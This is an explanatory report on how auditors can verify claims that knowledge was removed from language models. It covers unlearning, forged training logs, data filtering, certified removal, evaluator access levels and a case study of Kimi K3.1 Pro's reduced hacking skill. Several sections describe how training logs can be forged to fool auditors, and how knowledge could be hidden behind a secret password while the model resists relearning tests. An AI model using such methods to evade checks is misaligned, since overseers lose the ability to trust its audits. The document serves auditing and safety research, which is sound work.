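The full weights aren't enough to verify every claim about removed knowledge, because some claims are about the training data or the removal procedure, and different data and procedures can produce the same weights. A record of training can help verify these claims if outsiders can check it. The best evidence comes from developers who keep the facts out of the training data, although their models may still learn some of those facts indirectly.

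### One file, two procedures

Whether knowledge was erased depends on how the weights would have differed if the answer had been different, but someone inspecting the model has only the weights that training actually produced.

Suppose a model stores the last two digits of a birth year, 48, and the developer replaces them with 73 by adding 25 (counting from 0 again after 99). If the developer picked 25 at random from 0 to 99 and then discarded it, nobody can recover the year from 73, because every stored number was equally likely whatever the year. If the developer's procedure always adds 25, anyone who knows the procedure can subtract 25 and recover the year. Both procedures leave exactly the same file, but only the first erases the year. Results in cryptography also imply that a developer could hide information in weights so well that no feasible inspection would find it without a key.

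This limit applies only to confirming erasure. An inspector who finds the year in the weights has shown that it wasn't erased, whatever the procedure was. To confirm erasure, the inspector needs to know how the procedure would have treated other answers. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the training and removal with different answers in the data. Researchers can do this with small models and invented facts, but for the largest models it would mean repeating the original training.

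### Two training sets for the same model

Weights also can't prove that a developer trained a model without particular data, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues.

1. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change.
2. Different batches can have the same average. If three examples would change a weight by 2, 4 and 6, and three others would change it by 3, 4 and 5, either batch changes it by 4.
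3. Large batches from the same source have similar averages anyway. Let σ² be the variance of the changes from single examples, added up over all the weights, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. The probability that a batch's average is at least ε away from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000.
4. A developer who has to delete an example can therefore go through the training log, find every batch that contained it, and replace each with a batch that doesn't contain it but has almost the same effect.
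5. The edited log describes training without the example, but it leads to the same weights. An auditor who recomputes the steps has to allow for small rounding errors, and will accept the log if the replacements are within that allowance.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, by drawing many batches from the other examples and keeping the one whose effect on the weights was closest to the original batch's. With batches of 1,000, the forged step gave weights about 10⁻⁶ away from the originals. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they could draw from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data.

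"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning can't be a property of the weights, since training with or without the deleted example can produce the same weights. An ordinary training log doesn't prove unlearning either, because a developer can forge it. The paper defines unlearning by the procedure used, and argues that an outsider can audit only whether the developer ran a particular procedure designed to be audited.

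This is a strong argument about which data a developer used, but forging removes no knowledge. The forger leaves the weights alone, so anyone who could read a birth year from them before still can. The forger also chose the replacement batches to imitate the deleted example, and would have chosen others if that example had been different. So even if a log lists only permitted examples, the choice of those examples can carry information about a forbidden one.

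### How hard is it to forge a log?

Later researchers doubt that a developer could forge a training log without an auditor noticing. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a particular training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on the saved weights, and they held at every point the researchers sampled.

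Baluta and colleagues also want auditors to reject any error, because a computer with the same software, hardware and random seeds should repeat a calculation exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that this works only under ideal conditions. The researchers reproduced a small network's training exactly on the same graphics card, after turning off an optimisation that changes the order of additions. On a different card, the result was off by about 10⁻⁶. A rule that allows no error would therefore reject an honest developer whose original hardware was no longer available.

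Suliman and colleagues instead compared forging errors with ordinary recomputation errors in four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest recomputation error at standard precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that developers often use to train language models, it was still about 100 times as large.

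Replacing a single example was easier. In a batch of 100 with bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the recomputation error. In other tests it was nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example and the stage of training. The error tended to be small when the model already predicted the deleted example well, because such an example hardly changes the weights. But a forger has to replace the example everywhere it appears, including early in training, when it probably changed the weights most and is therefore harder to replace.

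Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, offer a theoretical reason why good replacements are rare. Think of each example as a point in a space with d dimensions. Under some smoothness assumptions, the volume of points whose effect is within ε of the deleted example's shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving ε divides this bound by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Dixit and colleagues infer that a successful forger would need very unusual examples, which an auditor could pick out with statistical tests. However, their proof concerns continuous data such as measurements, whereas text consists of separate tokens, so the volumes don't carry over directly to language models.

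These replies make a full training log much more credible, but they don't help an auditor who has only the final weights, because every check uses the batches and the weights saved during training. None of these studies tested the checks on a large language model. An auditor would also have to recompute many steps. If a developer forged 10 of 10,000 steps and the auditor recomputed 100 at random, the chance of including a forged one would be just under 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to recompute about 2,600 steps. The auditor would also have to confirm that the log begins with random weights, since otherwise the developer could have trained on the forbidden data before starting the log.

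### The same data in a different order

An honest developer may need a training record too, because the result of a removal method can depend on the order in which the model learned things. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent and NPO. They proved that when two simple linear models learn the same two datasets in different orders, gradient ascent makes them diverge.

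Gradient ascent pushes a model away from the right answers, and pushes harder the further away the model already is. If two models differ by 0.1 in some weight and each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, they differ by about 3.8 after 20 steps. They can't both be close to the same retrained reference by then, so a method that ignores the order of training can't guarantee that its result will match a retrained model.

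Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented facts, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, differing only in when the refusal stage came, and then tried to remove that stage from all of them. The other three stages always came in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would have produced the same reference model for all four versions, apart from chance.

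The versions responded very differently to the same removal procedure. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. In some of the larger models, the effect on math accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between versions. In all but one combination of model and method, removal was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the material.

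The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. Yu and colleagues taught another Llama model two wordings of the same unsafe answers, plus refusals, in six orders, and then removed one wording. Only that wording became improbable in four cases, while both did in the other two. Someone who knows the removal method but not the training history may therefore be unable to predict whether the method will suppress one wording or several.

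The proof and experiments don't cover methods that also train on the retain set, prepare for removal during the original training, or have formal guarantees. Most developers use some retained data. The result is a reason for caution about the simplest form of a popular family of methods, but it doesn't show that matching a retrained model is impossible.

### Keeping the facts out of the training data

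If nothing in the training data depends on an answer, the weights can't depend on it either. A developer who filters the data well enough can therefore support a claim of erasure without evidence from the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents about the dangerous subjects.

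The filter first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. These flagged documents made up 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A small classifier then selected which of them to remove. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

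O'Brien and colleagues also had to change the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They used 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and a second set of 1,076 questions for which the model rated each answer separately. On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

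The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models trained on filtered data regained much less knowledge than models protected by circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Rosati and colleagues showed that this resistance has limits, using a much shorter attack at a high learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues used one fairly low learning rate for their main attack. The two teams also scored the models on different versions of the test, so their results aren't directly comparable.

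Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text is a better test of whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because they can't learn the answers from such text. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. Suppressed knowledge often returns after such training, so the result fits the simpler explanation that the filtered models had never learned most of the material.

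A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the question. These results don't count against erasure, since the answers were in the prompt, but they do mean that filtering offers little protection against someone who already has the right document.

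Filtering is more useful when the information is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect truly dangerous training material to be harder to assemble.

### Filtering compared with suppression during training

Filtering does not always make a subject the slowest to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion weights on web text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of the text. For some models, they also did one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents every 50 training steps.

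They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows how much text this took for the largest models. The token-level filter hides individual medical tokens instead of removing whole documents.

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million |
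| Token-level filter | 0.23 million |
| Document filter with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

The model trained with gradient ascent on medical documents needed about 20 times as much text to relearn medicine as the model that had only the document filter needed to learn it. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model was never trained on a subject, because a model trained to predict the material badly can take much longer to learn it than a model that never saw it.

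Gradient ascent may leave more information in the weights than filtering does. If a document gives someone's birth year as 1948, gradient ascent makes 1948 less probable for that person. Someone inspecting the weights might then identify the year because it is unusually improbable. Filtering out the document would leave no such trace.

The document-filtered model's quick recovery is less worrying than it looks next to the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because the two studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens is about one book, too little to teach a model most of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted every token in medical papers, including the ordinary words, so much of the gain may have come from learning how such papers are written. Some medical knowledge had probably also survived in the retained text. Glarou and Jaggi caution that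 a model can still learn about a subject even when the developer selects the data very carefully.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading AI laboratories do some basic filtering of training data for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal details and sexual content before training, and says that filters for individual harms will come later. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements about filtering in 2025 and found none that explained exactly what the developer had removed and how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

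According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

### What a filter leaves behind

Filters miss documents. If 10,000 documents mention a fact and a filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and a model may learn the fact from those. A blocklist can miss a document that uses slang, a code name or another language.

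Checking a sample of the retained documents helps only a little. If a developer inspects 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing forbidden, the developer can be about 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the retained documents are forbidden. But training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, and a set of 400 million could still include nearly 400,000 forbidden ones.

A model can still infer some facts after a developer removes every training document that states them. For example, it may be able to work out a step in a dangerous procedure from several harmless papers. Rathi and Radford mention that early language models sometimes seemed to know things that were not in their training data. A developer who wants to erase a fact also has to find the documents that reveal it indirectly.

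Deleted information can also survive in other people's records. *Forget Unlearning* (2023) considers people who decide whether to delete their data after seeing what a published model reveals. For example, a model might reveal that one person has an inherited illness, and that person's relatives might then withdraw their records. If the first person later asks for deletion, someone could still infer the illness from the relatives' missing records. Retraining from scratch on the remaining records therefore doesn't guarantee the person's privacy.

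### Retraining, certified removal and proofs of computation

If a model has already been trained on the data, the developer can retrain it without that data. This guarantees a retraining match only if the list of data to remove is complete and the developer actually did the retraining. Schemes such as SISA also require the developer to have divided the data before the first training run.

Certified removal replaces retraining with a faster procedure and a mathematical proof that the result is close to a retrained model. The usual standard is the ε and δ tolerance described in the first section. If δ is zero and a fact can't be inferred from the retained data, this guarantee limits what anyone could learn about the fact from the weights. Suppose again that the WHO's founding year is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949. Whichever year was in the deleted documents, the procedure's output probabilities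 must be within a factor of e^ε of those for the same retrained reference, so the probabilities for the two years are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. For ε = 0.1, even a perfect reader of the weights could guess the year correctly at most 55% of the time.

Such a guarantee holds only if the assumptions in its proof do. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) notes that most of the proofs require training to have a single best solution, which rules out language models. A few newer methods avoid this requirement. One, rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continues training without the deleted data. However, its proof covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and developers train language models on small batches.

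Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built a test that can expose a false guarantee. In each run, they trained a model on a random half of some candidate batches, removed those batches, and had an auditor guess from the final model which batches they had used. After a perfect removal, the auditor would be right half the time. They converted any accuracy above that into a minimum value for ε.

The test was tried on a set of images and on text by Shakespeare. The minimum ε was very small for two methods with proofs, one of them rewind-to-delete. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained data, it often exceeded 50. At ε = 50, one probability can be about 5 × 10²¹ times the other, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

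The small values don't prove that the certified methods worked, because a better auditor might have guessed more batches correctly. The test also repeats the training and removal many times, which shows how the procedure treats different data. A single file of weights can't show this, but nobody could afford to run the test on a frontier model.

Even a sound proof applies only if the developer followed the procedure. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a developer gives cryptographic evidence that it did a calculation correctly. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data, which matters when the data is private or dangerous. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and includes defences against two published forging attacks.

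A proof of this kind could show that a developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset by particular steps. Users would still need assurance that they are talking to that model. Someone would also have to check the dataset for rewordings of the forbidden fact, because a proof that one document is absent doesn't rule them out.

### Facts kept outside the weights

A developer can make deletion easier to check by keeping facts out of the weights from the beginning. A limited memory language model learns to look up facts in a separate database instead of memorising them. The developer deletes a fact by removing its entry, and an auditor can compare the model's answers with and without the entry while the weights stay the same.

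Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, did this with a model of 382 million weights. They asked it each question under three conditions:

- with the full database;
- with the fact deleted but the rest of the database available;
- with the fact deleted and the database switched off.

A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model answers correctly only when it can use the remaining database entries, those entries must have helped.

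Raeesi and Roed tested 12,228 deletions using 13 databases and six styles of question. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With the rest of the database available, the rate was 0.7% for the database released with the model and up to 13.6% for databases they had designed to be difficult.

The difficult databases contained facts that could be inferred from other entries. In one case, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States and its versions under other names, but the model still named the capital using an entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government. The model's settings probably made such recoveries more common, because it received the closest remaining entry even when that entry wasn't a good match. Changing the style of the question made much less difference than changing the database.

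The 0.11% figure is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems. The model had learned to look facts up, so it might fail to answer without the database even if its weights contained some of the facts. Even with the full database, it answered only about a third to a half of the questions correctly. Raeesi and Roed recorded only its most probable answer, and did not fine-tune the model or examine its activations. A relearning test with the database switched off would show whether any of the deleted facts were already in the weights.

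## What access does each safety claim need?

Only training records can establish erasure. Queries, fine-tuning and inspection of the weights can show that erasure failed, and can put limits on weaker claims such as prompt resistance. The claim a developer needs depends mostly on what people can do with the model after release.

### Six claims and four kinds of evidence

In the table, refuting a claim means showing that it is false, bounding it means showing a limit on how badly it can fail, and establishing it means showing that it is true. Each entry includes its main assumption. The last column also assumes that an auditor can match the records to the released weights.

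| Claim | Black-box queries | Fine-tuning service | Full weights | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested silence | Establish, for the version tested | Adds nothing | Establish, if the product runs these weights | Establish, if no training text depends on the fact |
| Prompt resistance | Refute; bound, if test questions resemble real ones | Bound, if training recovers at least as much as any prompt | Refute; bound, if the search for prompts is thorough | Establish, on the same condition |
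| Fine-tuning resistance | Refute, if a prompt alone brings the fact out | Refute; bound, for the kinds of training tried | Refute; bound, for more kinds of training | Establish, on the same condition |
| Erasure | Refute, if the answer is hard to guess | Refute, if a control does not learn the same answers | Refute, if a control shows no such trace | Establish, on the same condition; bound, if the removal method has a valid proof |
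| Retraining match | Refute, with retrained references | Refute, if references respond differently to the same training | Refute, with several references | Establish, if the developer retrained without the whole forget set; bound, if the method has a valid proof |
| Non-use | Refute, if the fact had no other source | Refute, on the same condition | Refute, on the same condition | Refute, if they list the data; establish, if they are complete and genuine |

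Access to a model's weights can't establish erasure, because two removal procedures can leave identical weights even if only one of them erases the knowledge. The weights determine the model's answer to every prompt, so in principle they are enough to establish whether it is prompt-resistant. In practice, nobody can check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of just ten tokens.

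An evaluator with access to a fine-tuning service can set an upper limit on how much knowledge prompts could recover, because fine-tuning almost always recovered at least as much as the best prompts in Che and colleagues' experiments. But recovering knowledge through fine-tuning doesn't refute a claim that the model resists prompts, since there may be no prompt that recovers the same knowledge.

Training records can establish prompt resistance without querying the model, because no prompt can extract a fact that was never in the weights. The condition in the table does not hold for facts the model can infer.

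Whether a fact was erased and whether the developer used a particular page are separate questions, and evidence about one may not answer the other. If a model gives a birth year it couldn't have guessed, the year has not been erased, but the model may have learned it from a different page than the one its developer promised not to use. In that case, genuine records might show that the developer kept the promise even though the year remains in the weights.

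A developer who trained a model on dangerous material and then applied a removal method without a proof can't establish any claim below the first row. The developer can honestly report only a bound on prompt resistance and fine-tuning resistance.

### Three kinds of release

A company that offers a model only through a fixed interface mainly needs to show that users can't recover the targeted knowledge by prompting. It can bound how much prompting could recover by trying a wide range of prompts and by fine-tuning its own copy. If the knowledge returns only after fine-tuning, a prompt the company hasn't tried might also recover it.

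A test result covers only the model version tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that providers sometimes update a model silently, and that outsiders then can't reproduce earlier findings. They advise investigators to keep transcripts, times and the interface's version number. They also list as an open problem how to prove which model version produced an answer. Without such proof, an auditor who tested a model in March can't show that customers were using the same version in April.

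A company that sells fine-tuning needs its model to resist fine-tuning on as many examples as a customer could use in total. Suppose the service accepts 1,000 examples per job but lets customers continue training a model from an earlier job. Ten jobs add up to 10,000 examples, so a test with 1,000 is too small. The company can cap the total and screen the examples. Testers should attack with the screen on if the company's claim is about the service, and with it off if the claim is about the weights.

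Once a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can limit how much an attacker trains it, or withdraw it if a test goes badly. The developer therefore needs either to erase the knowledge or to make it so hard to recover through training that an attacker would do just as well starting from a model that never had it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. Mid-training is a stage between the original training and the final tuning, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from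 both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives test scores of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

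These figures would refute any claim that the skill is gone, whether by suppression or by erasure, though Moonshot made no such claim. It published a comparison that few developers offer, between a model trained with security material and one trained without it. The version with that material beat Kimi K3 by 57.2 points and the released version beat it by 47.7, so five sixths of the improvement remained. If the two training runs were otherwise alike, most of the skill didn't depend on the security material. A model that is very good at programming can apparently work out much of what that material would have taught it, just as a model can work out an inferable fact.

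The 9.5-point drop may also be less reliable than it looks. The four scores match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes on a test with 21 tasks. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the number of tasks must be either a multiple of 21 or at least 200. With 21 tasks, the drop would be two tasks, with a standard error of about 11 points. A tester who treated the two models' results as independent would need roughly 200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size.

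Non-use is the claim closest to what Moonshot did, but it can apply only to the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The test scores can't establish non-use even for the later stages. An auditor would have to see the training records for those stages, and a claim about the whole model would also require K3's training records.

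Further tests could settle some of the remaining questions. Someone could fine-tune the released model on ordinary code with no security material. If its score rose to about 90%, the missing skill was probably already in the weights. Moonshot would need to fine-tune the version trained on security material in the same way to show how much the code itself teaches.

A tester could also look for particular facts that nobody could guess, such as technical details of published exploits. The tester would fine-tune the model on the details of some exploits, then ask it about others. Exploits published after the model's training would serve as the control. This would show whether the weights contain specific hacking knowledge, which a test of general skill can't show.

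Outside organisations have also measured the skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested the earlier model on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a working exploit. Giving K3.1 Pro the same test would show how much it improved on tasks that Moonshot didn't choose. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

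Moonshot's main defence of the release doesn't depend on any of the six claims. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This roughly fits AISI's finding that the model is level with the best closed models of June. But as AISI points out, people can remove an open model's safeguards, so attackers get the ability without the protections that a closed model's developer can apply.

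### Should developers have to show erasure?

Roger, who designed the split-fact test with Deeb, argues that it is easier to check whether knowledge was removed than whether a model resists every prompt. Testing resistance properly means finding the one clever prompt that works, and a developer can block known prompts one at a time without fixing the underlying problem. Fine-tuning favours the attacker much more, because even a crude attempt tends to recover a lot if the knowledge is there, and such attempts are harder to block individually. If moderate effort recovers nothing, that is therefore better evidence when the tester fine-tuned the model than when the tester only prompted it.

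Roger also doubts that developers can rely on giving dangerous knowledge only to the right people, because a company usually can't tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. If the knowledge is removed from the model, the company doesn't have to decide who should get it.

He accepts that his argument depends on fine-tuning being hard to resist. A developer who could make a model resist all fine-tuning could also hide knowledge behind a secret password, and a relearning test would find nothing. SpecDef already blocks ordinary fine-tuning without erasing anything. A tester with the full weights can look for a known defence like this and undo it, but a tester using a fine-tuning service can't. Removal is easier to check only when the tester has good reason to think the method doesn't interfere with training.

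Some people think the relearning test is too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed from a model, the gap might have such a distinctive shape that a little fine-tuning would let the model fill it in. Roger replies that an attacker could then fill it in too. The formal definition of erasure supports his reply, because if the shape of the gap reveals the missing facts, the weights still carry information about them.

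The main objections to requiring erasure are practical. The standard removal methods don't erase what a model learned in its original training, so a strict rule would force many developers to filter their data and train again. Even then, a capable model may be able to work out the excluded skill from permitted material, as Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have done. Deeb and Roger concede that knowledge may be safe enough if it is hard enough to reach.

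Checking for erasure also requires deeper access, which creates risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists several. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to bypass them, and that information could leak. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and internal design. A malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally pass secrets between them. More access could also make the weights easier to steal.

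Charnock and colleagues still think companies can probably manage these risks. An interface can let evaluators run some of the deeper tests, such as the split-fact test, without having a copy of the weights. Companies can also use temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do.

Requiring developers to show that knowledge was erased makes the most sense for models with downloadable weights, because developers can't limit what attackers do with them. For a model behind a fixed interface, meeting this requirement would take a lot of work and add little protection against misuse, though it may still be needed to satisfy a deletion request.

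### What outside evaluators actually get

Charnock and colleagues found that companies often limit outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Evaluators also get little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With that access, an evaluator could show that the model did not reveal the knowledge in the tests that were run, and perhaps catch a false claim of erasure, but could not confirm a true one.

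Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from lowest to highest: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They count fine-tuning as white-box access, so an evaluator at the middle level might see token probabilities and some activations but be unable to run a relearning test. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" should therefore state whether it includes fine-tuning.

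*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. It defines four levels of assurance and describes the lowest as the peak of current practice. According to the paper, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The inability to rule out deception matters most for claims of non-use, because a dishonest developer could omit a training stage from its records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to model internals and training processes, and they want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

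### What rules and commitments ask for

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice. They match the three standards it mentions (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes) to their own three levels. Under another standard, AEF-1, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the particular property under evaluation. For a claim of erasure, an auditor would need to be able to fine-tune the model, and would also need training records to confirm the claim.

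Privacy regulators can inspect AI systems and fine companies that ignore deletion requests. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions two companies, Everalbum and Clearview AI, that kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. The paper models an audit as a game. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, measured by the ε of certified removal, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. The auditor can't observe ε and treats a single failed test as a breach, so running more tests raises the risk of falsely accusing an honest company. If an honest company has a 5% chance of failing each test, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests.

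In Lin and colleagues' model of auditing, an auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company then removes data less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. They also find that auditors get better value by announcing how intensively they will inspect. Like most theory about certified removal, their formulas don't cover language models.

Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). According to Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), the companies also set January dates for control standards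 and board reviews.

These deadlines don't determine what the auditors may see. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the companies' new internal controls must monitor "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined yet. The accord doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot, its developer, is not one of the six companies.

### How to word an honest claim

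A developer can honestly claim to have removed knowledge from a model without waiting for better rules. The claim should identify the model version and the facts it covers, and describe the test, the training budget and the control. It should also report how often the same test recovers deliberately suppressed facts. A developer who filtered the training data should instead describe the filter, the training stages it covered and what a check of the remaining documents found.

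For knowledge that a company suppressed after training, the statement could read as follows, with invented numbers:

The company used NPO to suppress 1,000 listed virology facts in version 2.1 of its model. An outside tester fine-tuned the model on 800 of them, for up to 5,000 steps at each of five learning rates, then asked for the other 200 and got at most 9 correct answers. As a control, the tester did the same with 1,000 invented facts of the same kind that the model had never seen, and the model gave at most 7 of the 200 expected answers. The tester also taught a copy of the model another 1,000 invented facts and suppressed them with NPO. The same test then recovered 170 of the 200 held-out facts. The company claims only that version 2.1 resists this kind of fine-tuning within this budget, not that the virology facts are gone from the weights. It did train the model on documents that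 contain them.
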